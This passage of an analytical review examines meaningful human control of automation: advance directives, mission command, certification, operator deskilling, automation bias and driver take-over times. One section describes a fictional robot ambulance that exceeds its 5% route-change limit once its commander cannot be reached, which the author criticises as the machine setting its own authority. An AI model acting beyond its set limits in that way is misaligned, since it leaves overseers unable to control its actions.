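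Shneiderman does not want every device to combine high automation with high human control. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because a person has no time to intervene, so they need very careful testing instead. This conflicts with the common proposal to grade a machine's authority by risk. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), for example, would give AI full autonomy in routine tasks and only a supporting role in high-risk ones, such as controlling surgical robots. An airbag is hardly AI, but it acts alone when a life depends on it, and making it wait for approval would not make anyone safer. Risk is therefore a poor guide to how much a person should do unless designers also consider whether the person could do anything useful.

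The scheme has two weaknesses. First, as Shneiderman acknowledges, there is no agreed way to measure either axis, so a manufacturer can claim high automation and high human control for almost any product. Second, in his best examples, such as a pain pump, an elevator or a phone camera, the user starts the action and soon sees the result. The driver of a partly automated car mostly waits for something to go wrong, as do the people in the pain pump's control center. Shneiderman put the self-driving cars of 2020 among the designs with high automation and inadequate control, and he concedes that loss of skill and loss of vigilance remain difficult problems. His examples therefore refute the claim that automation always reduces human control, but they do not show how to preserve control for someone whose job is to supervise.

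### Command and certification in place of live control

Other authors accept that people will lose live control of some machines, and look for a substitute that can be put in place beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) is about military systems that people cannot follow as they run. Some, such as automatic defenses against cyberattacks, act too fast. Others, such as underwater surveillance vehicles, do so little for so long that nobody could keep paying attention. Swarms contain too many machines to follow at once.

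Devitt proposes an *advance control directive*, modeled on the advance care directives in which patients record the treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would sign the directive before a mission. It would describe the machine and the conditions in which it can work, the missions it may carry out, how much risk the commander will accept, and who is responsible for what. To prepare it, the commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers and engineers. The simulation would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones so that a person could judge their behavior at human speed.

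Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase differently. They find it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict them so that people can keep control. They add that an enemy can jam the radio link that live control needs. Their alternative is *mission command*, a practice that began in the Prussian army. The commander decides what a mission must achieve, why, and within what limits, and the subordinate, which in their version may be a machine, works out how.

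They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route will add more than 5% to the journey, the vehicle is to notify the commander and recommend what to do. Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2–3%, and the vehicle handles this by itself. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. When its message to the commander fails to get through, the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through the detour and approves it.

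Hepworth and colleagues regard the detour as the initiative a good human subordinate would show. It was probably the right choice, since waiting for a signal could have delayed the soldier more than the detour did. But the commander had little control. The vehicle exceeded the 5% limit as soon as nobody could enforce it, and the approval came too late to affect the choice. The order could have included an instruction for a lost signal, such as a second limit of 10%, but it didn't, so the vehicle decided for itself how far its authority extended.

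*Certification* moves the human role even earlier. According to Calvert, the engineering researcher M. L. Cummings argued in 2019 that meaningful human control is not enough for autonomous weapons, because people make mistakes when they work with automation and machines outperform them at various tasks. Cummings proposed certifying machines for the tasks they do better. In 2021, Skeete suggested that a senior person make the strategic decision to attack and that a system able to outperform humans then engage the target. Skeete acknowledged that nobody has settled how well such a system must perform, and that engineers have no established way to test for both the wrong actions it might take and the right ones it might omit.

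Calvert replies that certification is part of meaningful human control because tracing can lead to the certifier. This is fair if the certifier understands the system well enough to answer for it, but a certifier who only confirms that the paperwork is complete has no more control than an operator who approves every recommendation.

### Objections to control in advance

All these proposals rely on decisions that people make before they know exactly what will happen. Flemisch and colleagues warned that such indirect control weakens as delay and complexity grow, and Devitt's own model, the advance care directive, supports the warning. These directives have existed since the 1970s and have helped some patients, such as people with dementia. But Devitt reports extensive evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations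 are detailed enough to cover what happens. War is hardly more predictable. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, does not change its mind, and that its makers can restrict it to a few functions that people can plan for.

Control in advance suits machines that can safely do nothing when they meet something nobody planned for. The hospital shuttle can stop and wait. The vehicle carrying the wounded soldier has no equally safe option, because stopping may kill its passenger. Commanders and designers have to foresee much more for machines like this.

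Tracking is hard to prove. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system to respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", but when a system has learned from examples, its makers may not know what it is responding to. More photographs of wolves in snow would not have revealed that the husky classifier relied on the snow. Someone had to test it on a husky in snow. Devitt gives a military example, in which a sensor reports with 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck. That figure describes how well the image fits the system's model of a truck, and an enemy could produce a good fit with cardboard wheels. Calvert concedes that tracking is "more difficult to capture" than tracing, and leaves each system's designers to define and check the relevant reasons.

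Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly anticipate this problem. They accept less than perfect reliability, with a reasonable threshold that depends on the system's purpose. This makes the standard achievable, but testers cannot use it to choose which situations to try. Operating limits help more, because a shuttle on one hospital path can meet far fewer surprises than a car that may go anywhere. Much of that advantage is lost if an enemy tries to deceive the system.

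Another worry is that if everyone has a little control, nobody will have to answer for the result. Meaningful human control is supposed to prevent *responsibility gaps*, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Hepworth and colleagues reply that such gaps are an illusion, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon. That argument overlooks how little the people in the chain may understand about the system. Many people made decisions about MCAS, but its designers did not appreciate its limits. According to Shneiderman, they believed that it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots had no training in how to override it. The pilots therefore did not know enough about the system to answer for it.

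Tracing is a better reply, because it requires at least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. A system fails this test if its manufacturer cannot name such a person before it goes into use. Appointing someone by decree does not solve the problem, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that courts may find it hard to hold people responsible without the relevant control. The condition is hard for a large company to meet, since many people each understand one component and perhaps nobody understands how they all work together.

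In the maritime paper, Albrecht and colleagues raise the most radical objection, that meaningful human control is unworkable in some uses. They consider control meaningful only if an operator is significantly involved in the system's decisions and has the expertise to judge them. Even the first requirement is hard to meet underwater, because water absorbs radio waves, cables have a limited range, and sound signals arrive late. Nobody on shore can supervise each of a vehicle's decisions under these conditions. If someone must be able to answer for each decision, as may be the case with weapons, they would rule out highly autonomous systems and use machines that support human decisions. Where a use raises no special ethical concerns and tests show that the risk is low, they would accept other kinds of oversight.

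A defender of tracking and tracing can reply that this conclusion follows from a narrow definition. Neither condition requires an operator to be close to individual decisions, so an underwater vehicle that maps the seabed could satisfy both without a radio link, much as the shuttle does. Albrecht and colleagues hold that a person can genuinely answer for a decision only by being close to it. The drunk driver is a counterexample, because people answer for harm they could no longer prevent when it happened. But the driver could foresee that kind of harm, and the two sides disagree about how precisely a person must foresee an outcome to be responsible for it. The owner of a mapping vehicle can foresee that it might damage a reef. A commander who sends a weapon to find its own targets knows much less about whom it will kill. The objection is therefore much stronger for weapons than for survey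 vehicles.

### Whose ability has to match

In the single-scale account, matching concerns only the operator, whose share of the work must stay within what they can handle. The other accounts involve more people and change the skills each person needs.

| Account | What matching means | Whose ability it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing | The system does only what somebody understands well enough to answer for | At least one person in the chain of design and use |
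| Calvert's framework | Each group can carry out its own part of the control | Users, remote supervisors, trainers, designers and regulators |
| Two dimensions | Each function goes to whichever of the person or machine performs it better | The user, and any staff who monitor the machines |
| Meaningful human command | The machine's freedom extends no further than the commander's foresight | The commander, before the mission |
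| Certification | The machine does only what tests have shown it does well enough | Testers, certifiers and whoever approves its use |

The abilities needed to write a control directive can differ greatly from those of a good operator. Devitt thinks that people who write directives need patience, attention to detail and skill in reasoning about probabilities, but less courage in the face of danger. They also have advantages that a driver at 74 mph lacks, such as time to think and colleagues to consult. They can still be wrong, as Boeing was about how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS.

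Moving control to an earlier stage relieves the operator only if it also removes the operator's task. The hospital shuttle has no driver who could fail, while a BlueCruise driver must still notice a stopped car. Better decisions at Ford could make that task easier or rarer, but as long as the task exists, the driver must be able to do it.

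## How autonomy wears down the ability to supervise

A driver needs to be able to notice a stopped car after a year of hands-free driving as much as on the first day. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation of why this ability may not last. She wrote mainly about industrial plants that ran automatically while human operators stood by. Designers often saw the operator as unreliable and automated as much as they could. They left the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and the operator ended up with two main jobs, watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

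### From fewer actions to lost skill

Operators who only watch soon lose their picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. They needed time to build up a mental picture made of predictions and decisions, including what they meant to do next, rather than a list of readings. Someone who has not been controlling the plant has no such picture, and in a hurry can act only on the little information immediately visible.

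People also find it hard to keep watching. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Watching an empty interstate is probably closer to that task than watching a busy city street. Designers can add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Plants sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so the trend becomes visible only when the controller can no longer compensate.

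Over a longer period, people lose the skill itself. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level quickly and smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. The experienced operator is better at judging how much to adjust and when, but this judgment deteriorates without use. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore control the plant like a beginner.

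All these losses matter at the moment of take-over. An operator who is out of practice cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction, and each further correction adds to the workload. Something has probably gone wrong with the plant already, so it needs unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that the operator at that point should be more skilled than average and less busy, when automation has tended to make them less skilled and the failure has made them busier. (How long people take to recover their picture of the situation is a separate problem, and a large one.)

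Even a fully attentive operator cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules if it makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more variables. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear how reliable the operator's judgment of the results is.

Frequent faults would keep operators in practice, but the most successful automated systems rarely need anyone to step in. Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that these systems may need the greatest investment in training. The first operators may hide the problem because they learned by running the plant manually, but their successors will not have that experience.

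The paper's argument is based on other people's studies and observation of industrial plants, not on an experiment of its own. Some steps in the argument are easier to test than others. Researchers can make an automated aid fail in a laboratory and see what people do next, but following the same people for years is much harder.

### Experiments in which the automation fails

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the short-term part of the argument. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to choose between options. Depending on the level of automation, people decided alone, the program advised them or acted with their permission, or the program decided by itself. When the program failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide, and the amount of control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they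 lost. Endsley and Kiris attributed most of the loss to a change from active to passive processing, in which people could still read the information but no longer worked anything out from it.

In a later study, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested 30 people at various levels of automation on a task that required continuous control. This time awareness tended to rise with automation, and the level of automation had almost no relation to how well people coped after a failure.

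In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, or if it also took over a later function, such as choosing an action as well as analyzing information. Because the experiments measured performance in different ways, Onnasch and colleagues only ranked the conditions within each one. They calculated the correlation between the ranking by performance and the ranking by automation. A correlation of +1 means the two rankings match exactly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

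| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

On average, more automation went with better results in normal operation and worse results after a breakdown. The 1995 experiment fits this pattern strongly, with a correlation of −0.84 for both recovery and awareness, though the fall in workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021), a talk by one of the co-authors, compares automation to a tree, which does more damage when it falls if it is taller. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect.

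The size of the trade-off seemed to depend on where in the control loop the machine took over. Six of the experiments compared automation that only informed people with automation that also selected the action. Across these, action selection had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after failure. The second figure is rough, because only half of the experiments overall tested recovery, and few of those were among the six. But it fits the 1995 result, since people who still have to choose an action must keep thinking about the situation.

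Onnasch and colleagues found no threshold below which a designer could set the level of automation to avoid the costs, which makes matching harder. Every increase that helped in routine work seemed to bring some risk after a failure, so they rejected the simple rule that a medium level is best. They advised designers who worry about failures to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

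The analysis is limited by its use of ranks, which show the direction of an effect but not its size. Students took part in all but four of the experiments, and only three used experts. All the participants also knew they were in an experiment, where something was likely to happen.

### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Two habits explain much of the poor recovery. *Complacency* means checking a machine too little because it has worked well so far. *Automation bias* means relying on the machine's output instead of one's own judgment. This bias leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice.

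*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. All participants had correct instrument readings, and some also had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. When the aid failed to mention an event, participants with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, participants followed it in about 65% of cases, even though their instruments contradicted it. The participants were not professional pilots, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a cockpit.

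Someone who has seen a machine work ten thousand times, and who has other things to do, has good reason to check it less often, so complacency is not simply laziness. It becomes a problem when a rare failure can cause serious harm, as it can for a driver approaching a stopped car. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that applies this research to AI agents, adds that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before they have formed their own.

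Laboratory studies may understate the problem. Most present several failures in a session, and people get better at catching failures after the first. In a real plant or car, the first failure may be the only one, and it may come after years without trouble.

### The nuclear plant operators

The best-known contrary evidence comes from a study of professionals, Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They tested eight licensed three-person nuclear plant crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and the plant's behavior. Each crew used four versions of a computerized system for carrying out operating procedures, ranging from fully manual to highly automated.

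The crews began by testing the plant's pressure relief valves, one of which stuck open. Later a disturbance activated the relief system, and then the reactor shut down automatically, so the open valve kept causing trouble. Ideally a crew would quickly close a second valve in the same line to stop the plant from cooling too fast and losing coolant. Many crews did not think of this right away, and some never did.

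If the lumberjack effect held, crews with more automation should have had lower workload, poorer awareness of the situation and more difficulty handling the failure. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect of automation on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. Contrary to the prediction, awareness improved as automation increased.

They argue that the predictions come from simple tasks and do not extend to complex work. A student watching one display has little to draw on when an aid disappears, whereas a licensed crew knows the plant, follows several developments at once and shares the work. Two years earlier, Jamieson and Skraaning had questioned in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* whether the existing data were good enough to guide the design of complex workplaces.

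Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who conducted the meta-analysis, made five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important is that the valve failed while the automated procedure system kept working. A better aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but that is little evidence of what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives bad advice. They also objected to the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the experimenters compared their answers with those of experts, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

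Another objection is that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. The study also did not measure routine performance, which is one half of the trade-off. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed these reports too easily.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their skeptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios, giving the analysis much greater statistical power, and still found no effect on response time or task performance. They treated the operators' complaints with caution because people may dislike automation simply because it is new.

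The dispute was still going on in 2024. Endsley, who had run the 1995 experiment, accepted the stuck valve as a realistic failure but agreed with most of the other objections, and suspected that crews came to expect a fault after the first scenario. Endsley also pointed to a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% of which included a loss of awareness or an operator who was out of the loop. The list shows that the problem affects trained professionals in real cockpits, but it cannot show that more automation makes the problem more frequent, because it leaves out flights on which the crew lost track of the situation and recovered, or never lost track.

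Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that designers cannot infer the effect of a given level of automation directly from experiments on students. More automation of the right kind can leave a skilled crew no worse at handling a plant fault. But their experiment did not take the aid away from people who had come to depend on it, the case that worried Bainbridge. The crews also spent only a short time with each version, so the experiment could not show how years of use would affect their skills. Most experiments that found more automation harmful have the same limitation.

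### Doctors working without AI

Some of the first field evidence on longer use comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large intestine for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors' unaided detection rates changed after they had worked with such a system.

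The study covered four centers in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but its true size is uncertain.

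A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the drop. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so those in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference. The centers may also have been busier in the later period, or changed something else at the same time. A comparison group of similar centers that never introduced AI would have helped, because a drop there too would have pointed to another cause.

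Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were experienced, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognize a growth. Perhaps they had become used to waiting for the computer to mark something and searched less actively on days when it was off. That would be closer to complacency than to the slow decay that Bainbridge described. A reminder to search carefully might largely fix complacency, while lost skill would need retraining, so anyone trying to prevent more missed adenomas would need to know which problem the doctors had.

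Because AI use depended on the date, these doctors kept doing colonoscopies without it throughout the study. If AI did cause the drop, regular work without it was not enough to prevent that.

Evidence from other kinds of work is weaker so far. Mitchell and colleagues review studies from 2025 and 2026 that report losses in critical thinking and vigilance among people who use AI, and they warn that learners may never acquire the skills that experts now risk losing. They also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between regions of the brain. That does not establish a loss of skill, since anyone would expect less mental effort during a task that a machine is partly doing. Better evidence would come from testing the same people without the machine before and after months of use, alongside a group that never had it. (The effect on people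 who supervise AI agents raises further problems of its own.)

### Checking a match after use

An invented example shows how a decline in a supervisor's ability affects the match between that ability and the system's autonomy. Suppose the system's autonomy, *a*, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and the supervisor needs an ability of 0.3 + 0.4*a* to rescue the system after a failure. The requirement rises with autonomy because a more capable machine handles the easy problems itself and hands over only the hard ones.

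Before deployment, the designers test the operators and find an ability of 0.9. Even full autonomy requires only 0.7, so every level passes. But suppose that a year of use lowers ability to 0.9 − 0.5*a*, since operators of a more autonomous system get less practice. A level of autonomy now passes only if

0.3 + 0.4*a* ≤ 0.9 − 0.5*a*

which means that 0.9*a* ≤ 0.6, so *a* can be no higher than about 0.67.

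| Autonomy | Ability needed | Ability before use | Ability after a year | Still passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.50 | No |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 | No |

The original test was accurate, but it measured people who had not yet used the system. Designers have to check the system's autonomy against the ability people will have after using it.

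The timing of a second test matters as well. If ability at level 0.8 falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 over the year, it drops below the required 0.62 after a little more than eight months. A test at six months would measure 0.70, and the system would pass. Designers would have to keep testing until ability stopped falling, or set a level that allowed for the loss they expected.

A single number can't capture real ability, and nobody knows the true curves, but the numbers do show which measurements a designer would need. The people in the test should have used the system for as long as real operators will, and the failure should surprise them. If a pilot in a simulator knows that an engine will fail within the next hour, the test measures how well the pilot responds when prepared.

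### What slows the loss

Bainbridge suggested keeping operators in practice by having them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator where that would be impractical. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. They cannot use any simulator to rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to concentrate on general problem-solving strategies. The paper reports no test of these proposals.

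Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even if they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on these tasks. This suggests that a few minutes of steering by hand may preserve the wrong skill, and that pilots mainly need to practice working out where the aircraft is, what it should do next and whether the instruments are right. The study cannot show how quickly these abilities fade, because it tested only 16 pilots and had no record of how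 good each had been years before.

Seeing an automated aid fail helps prevent complacency. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some trainees see an aid make mistakes during training and only told others that it might. Those who had seen the mistakes checked the aid's advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. This exposure has to happen in training, because, as Bainbridge warned, operators would stop trusting a working system if artificial failures were added to keep them alert.

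Better displays are the other common remedy. A display can show the machine's goal, the reasons for it, and what is predicted to happen next, which researchers call transparency. Several reviews have found that this can improve people's awareness and help them recover from failures. The evidence is not uniform. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign in their 18 experiments that the type of display changed the trade-off, although there were too few experiments to rule it out. Bainbridge had identified a more basic limit, which is that an operator who thinks a failure very unlikely will not look at the display, however good it is. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, instead of slowly getting worse while the problem stayed hidden.

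Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations rotate supervisors before their attention fades, teach them to recognize fatigue, and keep routines that exercise their professional skills. Organizations can also use automation that hands some work back when people become disengaged, an option the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has examined for nuclear plants.

Every hour of manual work loses some of the automation's benefit. In a colonoscopy clinic, patients could be harmed, since a doctor working without AI may miss something the AI would have marked. Practice on a simulator or recorded examinations would avoid that, if it maintains the same skill. Practice could make much more autonomy acceptable. In the invented example, practice that halved the loss of ability would raise the highest acceptable level of autonomy from about 0.67 to about 0.92. A designer who wanted to count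 on that improvement would have to show that operators actually did the practice and could still rescue the system a year later.

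## Whether the human has time to step in

Practice can keep a supervisor's skills alive, but skills are no help to someone who learns of a problem too late. The time available to a supervisor runs from the first warning they can use to the last moment when acting would still help. In that time they have to notice the warning, understand the situation, decide what to do and do it. A person can serve as a fallback only if

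time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

Designers can easily misjudge when the human's time to step in starts and ends. It starts when the computer warns the person of a fault, which may be later than when it detects the fault. It ends well before a collision, because a car needs room to brake.

### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

Suppose a car traveling at 130 km/h, about 36 meters per second, warns its driver ten seconds before it would reach a stopped vehicle, and keeps its speed until the driver acts. The vehicle is 361 meters away when the warning starts. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², the car needs about 93 meters to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), so the driver must start braking within the first 268 meters, or 7.4 seconds. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 163 meters to stop and the driver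 has 5.5 seconds.

| Warning before impact | Distance to the obstacle | Time to start braking, dry road | Time to start braking, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 181 m | 2.4 s | 0.5 s |
| 7 s | 253 m | 4.4 s | 2.5 s |
| 10 s | 361 m | 7.4 s | 5.5 s |
| 15 s | 542 m | 12.4 s | 10.5 s |

To give the ten-second warning, the car must identify the problem when it is still 361 meters away. That is easy when the problem is on a map, such as the end of the stretch where the system may operate, but much harder when a load has just fallen off a truck.

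### How long drivers take

In a typical take-over experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator, perhaps reading or watching a film, while the car drives itself. Then the car issues a take-over request, or something goes wrong on the road ahead, and the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies provided 520 average take-over times, each for one group of people under one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

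Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which shows more clearly what makes drivers slower or faster.

| Change in conditions | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| A longer time available, instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of staying alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
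| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second take-over, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A warning by sound or vibration, instead of a visual one alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers took over more slowly when they had more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. The slowest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so it is weak evidence of how fast they could have taken over. Motivation may also explain why age had no consistent effect, since older drivers may react more slowly but take over more cautiously.

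Nearly all of these studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt, and drivers on real roads may be quicker. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found no single take-over time that suits all situations. They cite records of 1,143 take-overs from four vehicle manufacturers, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. The manufacturers' individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

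### Why the average is the wrong figure

Slow drivers are the most likely to crash, and the 2.72-second average doesn't show how slow they are. A manufacturer that compared this average with the 7.4 seconds available on a dry road could wrongly conclude that drivers have plenty of time. Liang and colleagues note that take-over times are usually skewed, with most people fairly quick and a significant minority much slower.

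Suppose that individual take-over times average 2.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 1.5% of drivers would then need more than the 7.4 seconds available on a dry road, and about 6% would need more than the 5.5 seconds available on a wet one. If a fleet of cars asked drivers to take over for a stopped vehicle 100,000 times, the system would fail about 1,500 times even on dry roads because the driver responded too late, although the average driver would have more than twice the time they need. Some of the late drivers would still avoid a crash by steering, and others would at least hit the vehicle more slowly.

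Experiments probably miss the worst cases. When a participant never responded, researchers left that person out of the average. Most of the studies also tested the same people under several conditions, and people were about a second faster the second time. An ordinary driver may get the first urgent request after months of uneventful driving, or while asleep. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot show how much time would be safe.

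Liang and colleagues recommend giving drivers their predicted take-over time plus a buffer to cover prediction errors and leave time to brake or change lanes. They found that drivers in ten earlier studies took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and that the total times those studies recommended left an average buffer of 6 seconds. Researchers have often given distracted drivers seven seconds in total, but Gold and co-authors found in 2013 that drivers with seven seconds still had poor awareness of the situation.

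Drivers may take a very early warning for a false alarm, especially if they cannot see anything wrong. Preferences for warning time also differ. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which older people preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15, while another study found 10 seconds acceptable.

### Hands on the wheel

Researchers also disagree about when a take-over is complete. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues prefer to measure until the first conscious input, which experimenters usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. They cite findings that the time people need to get physically ready varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A driver can grab the wheel when a chime sounds without knowing why it sounded.

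A driver can also turn the wheel by 2 degrees without understanding the situation. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which people with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard. A short take-over time can therefore be a sign of danger.

Where drivers look after a take-over suggests that they are slow to regain their understanding of the traffic. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite a 2024 study on real roads by Pipkorn and co-authors. Drivers in that study needed at least 15 seconds after a take-over before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving. At 130 km/h, a car travels 542 meters in that time. A driver whom an experimenter counts as back in control after three seconds may need another twelve to understand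 what the traffic is doing.

In all these experiments, something prompts the driver to take over. In 2022, TU Dresden reported on a study with the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA of what happens when the car fails to issue a request. People were only partly able to take over quickly and safely. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) adds that a secondary task made system errors harder to detect. Without a request, the first usable warning may be the car drifting out of its lane, and by then most of the available time has gone.

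### The unsafe valley

A driver using partial automation (Level 2) may get a warning from the car, but always has to be ready to notice hazards without one. Canellas and Haga (2020) object in *Unsafe At Any Level* that the driver must judge when to disengage the system but is unlikely to know when to do so.

Flemisch and colleagues describe an "unsafe valley" between Level 2 and Level 3 automation. At Level 3, the car drives itself under some conditions but may signal the driver to take over. Simple assistance leaves the driver busy enough to stay alert, and beyond the valley the car can manage without the driver's attention. In the valley, the car drives well enough that people stop watching, even though it still needs their supervision to be safe.

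Improving a machine can make the overall result worse if the human pays less attention. To use made-up numbers, suppose a car fails to deal with one hazard in 1,000, and an alert driver misses one in 100 of those failures. Together they miss one hazard in 100,000. Engineers then improve the car so it fails at only one hazard in 5,000, but the driver relaxes and misses one in five of the failures. Together they now miss one hazard in 25,000, four times as many as before. If the driver stopped watching entirely, the car alone would have to miss fewer than one in 100,000 to be safer than the original combination.

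Flemisch and co-authors presented the idea in 2016 and 2017 as a first sketch, and used Tesla's Autopilot as an example of a system in the valley. Shortly afterwards, a Tesla driver died in a crash while using Autopilot. One crash cannot establish the valley's shape, and nobody has measured where it begins or how deep it is. The mechanism is plausible, though, because researchers have separately observed that people check a reliable machine less and that they cope worse when it fails.

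Crash statistics could show whether the valley causes deaths, but they are easy to misread. One could divide the deaths in BlueCruise crashes by the system's billion hands-free miles, but comparing that rate with the rate for all driving would be misleading if people mostly use such systems on highways in good weather, where driving is safer anyway. Insurance claims are also hard to interpret, because cars with partial automation often have automatic emergency braking, which can work even when the driver is steering. If owners of these cars make fewer claims, the emergency braking may be the reason.

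A fairer comparison would use the same car model on the same kinds of road, with partial automation on and off. It would still have to account for when drivers choose to use the system, since they may switch it off when conditions become difficult. The NTSB's investigations of the two BlueCruise crashes cannot show how often drivers rely on the system too much, or how many crashes it prevented.

### The Tempe crash

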